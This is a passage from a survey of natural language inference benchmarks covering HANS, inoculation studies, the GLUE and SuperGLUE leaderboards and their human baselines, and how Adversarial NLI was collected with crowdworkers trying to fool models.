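| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
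| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

The conditions are nested, since every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap. The team kept the three groups of items separate by excluding subsequences from the lexical-overlap group and constituents from the subsequence group.

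For each heuristic, the team wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. A program filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times. Nearly any noun in the vocabulary made sense with any verb, so a system could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in these pairs.

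The team trained four systems on MultiNLI. One of them, SPINN, builds the meaning of a sentence by following its parse tree.

| System | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
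| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's average over the six groups is about 55%. The scores for each group show that it answered "entailment" almost every time rather than guessing. It got no items right when the subject and object had been swapped.

HANS is fairly hard for people too. Crowdworkers scored 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97%. Some premises, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", mislead most readers at first. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they were evidently not using the heuristics.

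### Gaps in the training data or an inability to learn

These failures may reflect MultiNLI more than the models, since its training set gives a model good reason to learn the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for 89% of these pairs. Of the exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not". Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted only 69 neutral pairs with complete overlap among about 392,000.

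Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell whether a model's failure on a challenge set comes from its training data or from the model itself. They took models trained on MultiNLI, fine-tuned them on a few challenge items, and retested them on both the challenge set and MultiNLI. If a model does well on both, its original training data probably lacked such items. If neither score moves, the weakness is more likely to be in the model. If the MultiNLI score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has artefacts that the other lacks.

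They applied this to five of the stress tests, and all three outcomes occurred. After training on only 100 items, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on word overlap and negation and kept its MultiNLI accuracy. The gap on misspelled words barely narrowed, even for a version of ESIM that also processes words letter by letter. The gap on length did not close either, but for ESIM it started at only 2.5 points.

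On numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 items, but its MultiNLI accuracy dropped substantially. It is unlikely that a network learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found an easier explanation. Three rules that involve no arithmetic label 82% of the number test correctly:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This settles 1,235 pairs, all correctly.
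- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
- Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

The program that generated the challenge set left artefacts in it, as crowdworkers had in SNLI. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* used the same method on RoBERTa models that draw inferences from tables.

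*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that the challenge scores rose there too, but the scores on the original test sets fell.

### Whether the gains transferred

A model can close the gap between its score on one of these tests and its ordinary score without learning anything general. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on MultiNLI plus a copy of every pair with "and false is not true" attached. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51% to 69%, close to its ordinary score. But the network had only learned to ignore that particular phrase, and it scored 49% when they replaced the phrase with "green is not red".

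McCoy and colleagues ran a similar experiment with HANS, adding 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to MultiNLI's training set. BERT and ESIM then scored almost 100% on every part of HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI accuracy did not fall. Decomposable attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right. The objection fails for this model because it ignores word order, so it cannot learn who visited whom from any amount of data.

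The team then withheld six templates at a time from the added data and tested BERT on them. BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects, and 84% on non-entailed items with relative clauses, up from 18%. But when the added data contained only non-entailed passives, its accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise entails nothing. The full HANS-style training also improved BERT's accuracy on a separate set of sentences comparing two things, written by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. Accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

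Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples, which they made by swapping the subject and object in MultiNLI sentences rather than copying HANS's templates. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as not entailed. A few such pairs should help with many constructions if BERT already represents syntax and has merely not learned that it matters for NLI, but only with swaps if BERT lacks the syntax.

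| BERT's accuracy on HANS | MultiNLI only | With 1,215 swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed: subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% |
| Non-entailed: relative clauses | 33% | 83% |
| Non-entailed: passives | 1% | 13% |
| Non-entailed: all overlap items | 28% | 73% |
| Non-entailed: subsequence | 5% | 23% |
| Non-entailed: constituent | 13% | 18% |
| Entailed: overlap | 96% | 77% |
| Entailed: subsequence | 99% | 85% |
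| Entailed: constituent | 99% | 97% |

MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. Some of the improvement came from answering "non-entailment" more often, which raises scores on non-entailed items and lowers them on entailed ones. Averaging the two scores removes most of this effect, and by that measure BERT gained 13 points on overlap but only about two each on subsequences and constituents. So the objection is largely right about word order, since enlarging the training set by only 0.4% was enough to fix errors on swaps and help with relative clauses. The evidence for it is weaker on passives and the two narrower heuristics, although more varied examples might have helped there too.

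### A hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI. On HANS items where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On items that swap the subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

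The runs used the same training data and architecture, so neither can explain the differences. Few pairs in MultiNLI contradict the heuristic, so a model can fit the dataset about equally well with or without relying on word order, and which it does depends on chance. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that generalized and those that used the heuristic had ended in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

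This also weakens conclusions from any single run. The original HANS paper reported 0% accuracy for BERT on swapped subjects and objects, which was at the bottom of the range. The average over 100 runs was 19%. A new training method that appeared to raise accuracy on the overlap items from 10% to 40% in a single run might have had no effect.

### Later models on HANS

Large language models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave GPT-4o the sentence pairs without any worked examples. It scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI, while their fine-tuned BERT models averaged 52% and 84%. They cite a score of 75% on HANS for GPT-3.5. The published scores don't cover the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and would probably score higher.

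These overall scores can hide a preference for one answer. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MultiNLI score to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences, and GPT-4o rejected entailment more often, which improves accuracy on HANS but reduces it on ordinary pairs.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been pre-trained. The models did poorly on HANS with no examples in the prompt and much better with a few, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since the team found almost no HANS text in the data it used to pre-train two similar models. But examples taken from HANS may work partly like inoculation, by showing the model what kind of trick to expect.

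Larger models can still learn the word-overlap heuristic if their training data favor it. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on synthetic pairs in which every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy fell towards zero on HANS items that have word overlap but no entailment. Synthetic pairs written by the same kind of model without this restriction had no such consistent effect.

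*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested how much models depend on particular kinds of word by removing all the nouns from MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. Without nouns, a reader often can't tell what a sentence is about, so the models must have relied heavily on the remaining words, regularities in the dataset or memory.

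### No ranking, and only known weaknesses

A challenge set cannot show which system is better overall. In the stress-test study, the system that did best on ordinary MultiNLI came last of six on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. Different systems did best on antonyms and negation, and a simple baseline did best on numbers. Averaging each system's six stress-test scores would not show which is better overall either, because the average depends on which tests researchers chose to build. Researchers have therefore used challenge sets alongside ordinary benchmarks, as Nie and colleagues did when they used the stress tests to evaluate models trained on Adversarial NLI.

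Passing one of these tests is also weaker evidence than failing it. A model that gets 0% on swapped subjects and objects has a definite problem, but one that gets 100% may have seen similar items in training, and may still fail on passives. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) describes further tests for definitions, compositionality and inferences like the FraCaS one about "at most ten". Each covers a weakness that somebody already suspected. Nobody can write a template for errors whose cause is unknown, and Naik and colleagues could not identify a cause for 26 of the 100 errors they read before building their tests.

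## 2018 to 2021: GLUE and SuperGLUE

While some researchers built tests of single weaknesses, others wanted one score for language understanding as a whole. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Most systems at the time could do only the task they were built for. To encourage models that carry what they learn about language from one task to another, GLUE included several tasks with very little training data.

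Anyone could download GLUE's test items, but not from a file that included the answers. Developers uploaded their system's predictions to a website, which scored them and listed the system on a public leaderboard. Users could submit only twice a day, which made it hard to tune a system to the hidden labels by trial and error. For a task with two measures, such as accuracy and F-measure, the site averaged the two. The overall score was the plain average of the nine task scores:

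GLUE score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 9.

Every task has the same weight in this average, so one of the 146 test items in the smallest task counts as much as about 2,700 items in the largest. The last two columns of the table give the scores for BERT and for crowdworkers from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019).

| Task | What a system decides | Training items | Test items | BERT | People |
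|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 1,000 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,000 | 1,800 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 7,000 | 1,400 | 87.1 | 92.7 |
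| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | 393,000 | 20,000 | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 5,400 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| RTE | entailment or not | 2,500 | 3,000 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | entailment or not, depending on a pronoun | 634 | 146 | 65.1 | 95.9 |
| Average | | | | 80.5 | 87.1 |

### Four inference tasks out of nine

The last four of GLUE's nine tasks are forms of NLI, so inference makes up 44% of the GLUE score. For the RTE task, the team merged data from four of the earlier RTE challenges and reduced the labels to two. The best launch baseline scored 59.2% on RTE, barely better than guessing.

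QNLI was built from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Wang and colleagues paired each question with single sentences from its paragraph and asked whether the sentence contains the answer. To keep systems from doing well by picking the sentence most similar to the question, the team kept pairs in which the most similar sentence lacked the answer, and an equal number in which the sentence with the answer was the most similar but another came close. The first release still had an artefact that allowed systems to solve an easier task, so the team replaced that release. QNLI is inference only in a loose sense, since a question is neither true nor false and nothing can follow from it or contradict it.

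WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of puzzles about pronouns. One puzzle is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Replacing "they" with each candidate gives two hypotheses. It follows from the sentence that the councilmen feared violence, but not that the demonstrators did. If "advocated" replaces "feared", the answers swap.

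### Why WNLI scores stood still

For the first year, no system on the leaderboard beat the majority-class baseline of 65.1% on WNLI, although people scored 95.9%. The original puzzles were written so that word statistics would not reveal the answer, and 634 training pairs are too few to learn much else from. About 65% of the test pairs are "not entailment", so a system that has learned a little can still score below the baseline, which always gives that answer.

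Some hypotheses in the development set also occur in the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training pairs gets the matching development pairs wrong. Two of the launch baselines scored 9.9% on the development set. Developers could hardly use it to tell whether a change had helped.

Wang and colleagues replaced their own models' WNLI predictions with the majority answer, and many later teams did the same. The identical scores of 65.1% therefore don't measure what those models could do. Some papers suggested that the task was broken, and the BERT paper referred to "the problematic WNLI set".

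In mid-2019, Microsoft raised its WNLI score from 65.1% to 89.0% by going back to the underlying pronoun puzzle and training a model to compare the pronoun with each candidate. Other researchers also made progress by generating extra training examples. The GLUE format had probably made the task harder, because it presents each candidate as a separate pair without showing that the system has to choose between them.

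### How 35 answers moved the average

Microsoft's MT-DNN was the first system to pass the human baseline on GLUE, scoring 87.6 against 87.1 on June 6, 2019. Its score on WNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, had risen by 23.9 points, which added about 2.7 points (23.9/9) to the overall score. Without that gain, it would have scored about 84.9, more than two points below the human baseline.

On a test of 146 items, a rise from 65.1% to 89.0% means 130 correct answers instead of 95. Those 35 additional answers about pronouns moved the result from clearly below human performance to "surpassing" it. The average rose by a few points, but it alone could not show whether the gain came from all nine tasks or from one.

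The result is also uncertain because WNLI has only 146 test items. At 89.0% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.1 points either way, or 0.6 points in the GLUE average. Sampling error on this one task could account for the whole half-point lead.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, launch | LSTM trained on each task separately | 63.9 |
| 2018, launch | LSTM with attention and pre-trained word representations, trained on all tasks | 70.0 |
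| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.2 |
| May 24, 2019 | MT-DNN | 83.9 |
| June 6, 2019 | MT-DNN with the new WNLI method | 87.6 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa | 90.8 |

BERT's gain of more than seven points over GPT is the largest between neighbouring rows after the launch. MT-DNN is BERT trained further on several GLUE tasks at once. In May 2019, about half of its lead over BERT came from RTE, where it scored 85.1% against BERT's 70.1%. Nangia and Bowman think its RTE classifier benefited from MultiNLI's much larger training set.

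### Crowdworkers with twenty examples

Nangia and Bowman obtained the human baseline by hiring crowdworkers and giving them short instructions for each task. Each worker practised on 20 examples, with the correct answers available, and needed to get at least 65% right to move on to the real task. The threshold was low because the platform could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer.

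The paper's subtitle calls the result "a conservative estimate", meaning that people could probably do better. On CoLA, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. The clearest case is QQP, whose gold labels mark "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" as a different question from one about which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education. Yet they mark "How do you know if you're in love?" as the same question as one that adds "or just attracted to someone". Nangia and Bowman could not work out instructions that matched such labels. BERT could learn the pattern from 364,000 examples, far more than the 20 given to the workers.

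The human score on QQP alone could have changed when a system first passed the human baseline. If people had matched MT-DNN's May 2019 QQP score, which was about 11 points higher than theirs, the human average would have been 88.3. The June version of MT-DNN would then have fallen short, and XLNet would have passed the baseline by 0.1 points a month later.

Nangia and Bowman also compared scores on only the items where all five workers had agreed, to separate unclear labels from hard questions. People scored 93.7 on these and BERT 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. This comparison favours people because it leaves out the items that divided them. It does support the view that the labels or the instructions had lowered people's scores on QQP and MRPC, since BERT's lead on QQP shrank from about 11 points to 3.5, and on MRPC people moved about a point ahead.

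BERT also needed far more data than people did. Fine-tuned on 500 examples per task, it scored 68.5 overall, and its accuracy on the matched part of MultiNLI fell from 86.7% to 61.8%. Nangia and Bowman concluded that future benchmarks might do better to focus on learning from small training sets.

### A diagnostic set outside the score

GLUE came with another 1,100 NLI examples that did not count towards the average score. The team took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, edited them slightly to form pairs, and labelled each pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse is neutral. Tags mark the linguistic phenomena in each pair, in this case quantifiers and double negation, so that developers can see what their system gets wrong.

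Scores on this set are correlations between a system's labels and the gold labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than uninformed guessing. Six language researchers who labelled a sample averaged 0.80, and the best baseline at launch scored 0.28. By July 2019 the best systems had passed the human baseline on the main benchmark but scored only 0.42 on this set. They performed at or below chance on some phenomena, including sentences with "or". The undated page *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* lists 0.53 for T5, a later Google model with an overall score of 89.7.

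Experts set the human score for the diagnostic set and crowdworkers set the main human baseline, so the two gaps are not quite comparable. But crowdworkers later scored 0.77 on a version of the diagnostic set with two labels, so expertise probably doesn't explain most of the difference. A better explanation is that the diagnostic set concentrates on constructions that are rare in ordinary data, where a system can ignore them without losing much of its score.

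Wang and colleagues also checked the diagnostic set for annotation artefacts. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on it, close to chance. This shows that the cues in those two datasets don't carry over to the diagnostic set, though the test would not have revealed cues peculiar to that set.

### How SuperGLUE's makers chose its tasks

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built SuperGLUE as a harder successor to GLUE because models had so little room left to improve on GLUE. They published an open call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to be within reach of most college-educated English speakers but beyond the best systems at the time. It also needed public training data, a simple format and a score that a program could calculate.

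The team then tested a BERT-based system and crowdworkers on the remaining candidates, and removed tasks that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. On PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowdworkers 84%, so the team removed it. On another task, judging whether a search query is a well-formed question, people scored 88.4% and BERT 82.3%, a gap the team still considered too small.

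SuperGLUE kept eight tasks, three of them with fewer than 1,000 training examples. Two of the eight, RTE and the pronoun puzzles, had been the hardest tasks in GLUE. In the puzzles, which GLUE had presented as NLI, a system now had to decide whether a marked pronoun refers to a marked noun. The other tasks included answering questions, identifying causes and effects, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

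On SuperGLUE, BERT++, a version of BERT first trained on related datasets, scored 71.5 overall, and people scored 89.8. The gap of 18.3 points arose partly because the tasks were chosen to be ones on which people did well and BERT did badly. It was a reliable sign that BERT had room to improve, but a weaker sign that the tasks would be hard for a different model.

### CommitmentBank and RTE

Two of SuperGLUE's eight tasks are NLI, so inference counts for 25% of the score, down from 44% in GLUE. One of them, CommitmentBank (CB), tests whether a model can judge if a writer or speaker seems committed to the truth of something they mention. The hypothesis is a clause taken from a larger sentence in the premise. In one example, a speaker asks "do you think we are, setting a trend?" and the hypothesis is "they are setting a trend". The label is neutral because the speaker is only asking. It would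 change if the speaker said "I know" or "I doubt" instead.

CB has only 250 training pairs and 250 test pairs. Annotators had originally judged the items on a seven-point scale, and Wang and colleagues kept only those with agreement above 80%. This made the labels clearer but removed the cases on which people disagree most.

SuperGLUE includes RTE with the same data as in GLUE. The best published accuracy had risen from about 56% at GLUE's launch to 86.3% by mid-2019, against 93.6% for people, and the SuperGLUE paper expected the rest of the gap to be difficult to close. In the paper's experiments, training BERT on MultiNLI before RTE raised its RTE accuracy from 71.6% to 79.0%, so part of the difficulty was the shortage of RTE examples.

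| Date of score | System | SuperGLUE score | CB accuracy | RTE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | 69.0 | 83.6% | 71.6% |
| 2019 | BERT++ | 71.5 | 90.4% | 79.0% |
| 2019 | People | 89.8 | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 | – | – |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 | – | – |
| October 2022 | PaLM 540B | 90.4 | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| October 2022 | ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 99.2% | 92.6% |
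| October 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | 91.2 | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 | 99.2% | 96.0% |

The October 2022 rows come from the leaderboard reproduced in *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), the report on Vega v2 by Zhong, Ding and colleagues. The dates are those of the leaderboard, and some systems had entered it earlier.

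### Fourteen months and twenty months

Two systems had passed SuperGLUE's human baseline by early January 2021: Microsoft's DeBERTa, an encoder with 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's T5 + Meena. Microsoft called the result a milestone but said DeBERTa was "by no means" at the level of human language understanding, since people can apply what they know to a new task with few or no examples.

Samuel Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, said in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that he saw no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond "a small remaining margin". At the time, no successor was in development.

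A model first scored above the human baseline on GLUE about 14 months after the benchmark's release, and on SuperGLUE about 20 months after its paper was published. The initial gaps between model and human scores were similar, at 17.1 points for GLUE and 18.3 for SuperGLUE, so SuperGLUE seems to have been somewhat harder to saturate.

How quickly SuperGLUE saturated depends on whether saturation means nearly matching the human baseline or fully matching it. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page that compiles leaderboard results, lists a score of 89.3 for T5 in October 2019. If that date is right, T5 closed all but half a point of the gap to the human baseline within about five months of the benchmark's release, and the last half point took another 15 months. On GLUE, BERT had closed 60% of the gap after about six months. The task filter guaranteed that SuperGLUE was hard for BERT, but T5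 was a much larger model.

The two averages also hide the fact that people remained ahead on MultiNLI and RTE long after June 2019. These were the last two GLUE tasks on which a system caught up. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining for best language representation* reports that T-NLRv5, a successor to DeBERTa, was the first to catch up on both. So for at least a year and a half, systems had a "superhuman" GLUE score while still trailing people on its two most conventional NLI tests. T-NLRv5 scored 92.5% on MultiNLI, compared with 92.4% for people, which was a tie because the human figure is based on about 500 items and has a margin of error of more than two points.

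### Were the systems superhuman?

Claims that models had beaten people carried weight because researchers had come to use these benchmarks to judge progress across the field. *GLUE* and *SuperGLUE* presented their tasks as a general evaluation of language understanding, and according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), GLUE had become "a general marker of progress for the NLP community".

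*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that the human baselines could not support claims of superhuman performance. By then, those baselines ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

The first problem is that people and systems answered different sets of items. Systems had to label every test item, while the human scores for RTE come from 500 of about 3,000 items and those for several other tasks from 100. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 3% of the test set and scored 89.0%. With a sample of 100 items, the true human score could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. That uncertainty alone could move the human average by almost 0.8 points in either direction, and DeBERTa's single model had passed that average by 0.1 points.

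Many of the workers also had little training and little reason to try hard. For most tasks they saw 20 to 30 practice examples. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers ran themselves. The pay for another reading task is unknown. However, most of the human scores are majority votes of several workers, which are usually more accurate than one person's answers.

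Declerck and colleagues also found gold labels they considered wrong. In an RTE pair, the premise is that countries with capital punishment have less crime, and the gold label for "Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime" is entailment. That label confuses correlation with cause. In a CB pair, a speaker says "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" and the gold label for "they've ever made a movie" is contradiction. Declerck and colleagues would call it neutral, because the speaker doesn't know.

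This second objection is weaker. CB's labels concern what the speaker seems to believe, and in ordinary English "I don't think they have" expresses the belief that they haven't. The critics make a stronger point about how regular such items are. In CB, a clause after "I don't think" is usually a contradiction, and a clause that the premise repeats without negation is usually an entailment. A fine-tuned model can learn that pattern and apply it even where a careful reader would hesitate. The paper gives examples of faulty labels but no error rate, so it is hard to say how much they lowered the human scores.

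Declerck and colleagues write that without a fair comparison, nobody can claim that either people or systems are better. This seems right for the overall scores, where the margins were a point or two. The systems led by much more on some individual tasks, but these include the reading tasks with the least reliable human scores.

### Ranking systems without people

Ranking the systems on the leaderboard doesn't require a human baseline, because they all answer the same items and are scored against the same gold labels. If the human raters were poorly paid or badly trained, a claim of superhuman performance can be false, but the order of the systems stays the same. Faulty gold labels can change the order, because a system near the top of the scale can gain points by reproducing the mistakes.

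The reply holds only while the differences between systems are large enough to be meaningful. In October 2022, Vega v2 led ST-MoE-32B by 0.1 points. Two more mistakes on the pronoun task, which has 146 test items, would have put Vega v2 in second place. Regardless of the human baseline, the overall score could no longer show which of the two systems was better.

RTE was still informative at that point. The five leading systems scored from 92.6% to 96.0% on it. Vega v2 led the next best of the five by 1.9 points, which is too large a gap to be explained by sampling error on about 3,000 test items. Averaging RTE with seven other tasks, several of them small or nearly solved, hid that difference.

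Vega v2's scores on SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets are another reason not to rely on the overall score alone. On the NLI diagnostic, which SuperGLUE kept from GLUE, its correlation was −0.004, no better than guessing, while the next four systems scored between 0.68 and 0.73 and people scored 0.77. On the gender bias test, it got a perfect score for consistency, which a program can get by always giving the same answer. Its team may well have submitted placeholder answers for both sets, since neither counts towards the ranking. If so, the top-ranked system has no meaningful results on the sets meant to explain the scores.

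Both leaderboards are now mostly a historical record. CodeSOTA describes SuperGLUE as "effectively retired", with no meaningful new submissions since late 2022, and lists Vega v2's 91.3 as the highest score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report results for their GPT, Claude and Gemini models on other tests and don't submit them to SuperGLUE, so the top of its leaderboard does not reflect the best systems of 2026.

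## 2019 to 2020: how Adversarial NLI was collected and what it showed

Models reached the human baseline on GLUE and SuperGLUE less than two years after each was released, and challenge sets tested only weaknesses that somebody had already thought of. Nie and colleagues tried to solve both problems with Adversarial NLI (ANLI). They paid crowdworkers to write any examples that a strong model got wrong, trained a new model on those examples, and then asked the workers to fool the new model. They ran three rounds of this.

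### Builders and breakers

The idea came from computer security, where some people built programs, others tried to break them, and the builders then fixed the faults. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) described a version for language called Build It Break It. Some researchers built systems, for example to judge whether a review is positive, and others wrote sentences to make them fail. *Mastering the Dungeon* (Zhilin Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Mechanical Turker Descent, a game in which crowdworkers wrote training examples for a program that plays text adventures. A worker earned a bonus if their examples produced a better model than a rival's.

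The closest precursor is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). Dinan, Humeau and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to detect offensive messages and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained it on 1,000 of these and repeated the process twice. Workers had to find subtler insults. Profanity appeared in 18% of the offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a model, but in less than 3% of those written to fool one.

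The last classifier had an F-measure of 67.6 on the adversarial messages, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the same number of ordinary messages. On ordinary messages, the last classifier did worse, scoring 83.7 to the other's 88.0.

### One round, step by step

Nie and colleagues named their procedure HAMLET, for Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training. A round works like this:

1. The researchers train a target model on existing NLI data.
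2. A worker on Mechanical Turk receives a passage, which serves as the premise, and a target label. The instructions describe entailment as "definitely correct", contradiction as "definitely incorrect" and neutral as neither.
3. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label and sees the probability that the model assigns to each of the three labels.
4. If the model chooses the target label, the worker tries again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model chooses a different label, the worker writes down why they think it failed.
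5. Two other people label each pair that fooled the model. If they disagree, a third person labels it too.
6. The researchers divide the pairs into training, development and test sets, train a new model with the additional training pairs, and start the next round.

One published example from the second round went through every step of the collection process. The worker received a Wikipedia passage defining melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, as opposed to ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered entailment, so the attempt succeeded. The worker then explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.

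The first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction, so contradiction became the gold label and the pair went into the development set. If the third verifier had chosen neutral, the verifiers would have overruled the writer, and the pair would have become a neutral training example. If the third had chosen entailment, the team would have discarded the pair.

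The procedure changed workers' incentives. For SNLI and MultiNLI, a worker could reuse any formula that produced valid hypotheses. Under HAMLET, workers received a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed verification, so a formula the model had already learned earned them little. A worker who found a new trick could still repeat it, but the next model would train on the results.

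### Training pairs and test pairs

ANLI has 162,865 training pairs, 3,200 development pairs and 3,200 test pairs. Every development and test pair fooled the model, and at least two verifiers confirmed the writer's label. The training set contains the remaining pairs that met both conditions, the pairs on which verifiers overruled the writer, and every pair that the model labelled as the writer intended. Nobody checked the labels in this last group.

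The published error rates imply that workers failed to fool the model in more than 80% of the training pairs, and that only about 6% or 7% of the pairs both fooled it and passed verification. A model trained on ANLI therefore learns mostly from pairs that an earlier model classified correctly, but is tested only on pairs that an earlier model got wrong.

The team also balanced the labels in the test set. They included pairs from "exclusive" workers, whose writing never appears in the training set, because Geva and colleagues had found that models can learn the habits of individual writers.

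### Three rounds against stronger models

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, WikiHow, RTE-5 |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
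| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Attempts that fooled it and passed verification | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Median time per verified pair | 125 seconds | 189 seconds | 157 seconds |

The passages average about 56 words in the development sets, compared with about 20 for premises in MultiNLI and 14 in SNLI.

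In the second and third rounds, the team trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt. This made it harder for workers to exploit the quirks of a single copy.

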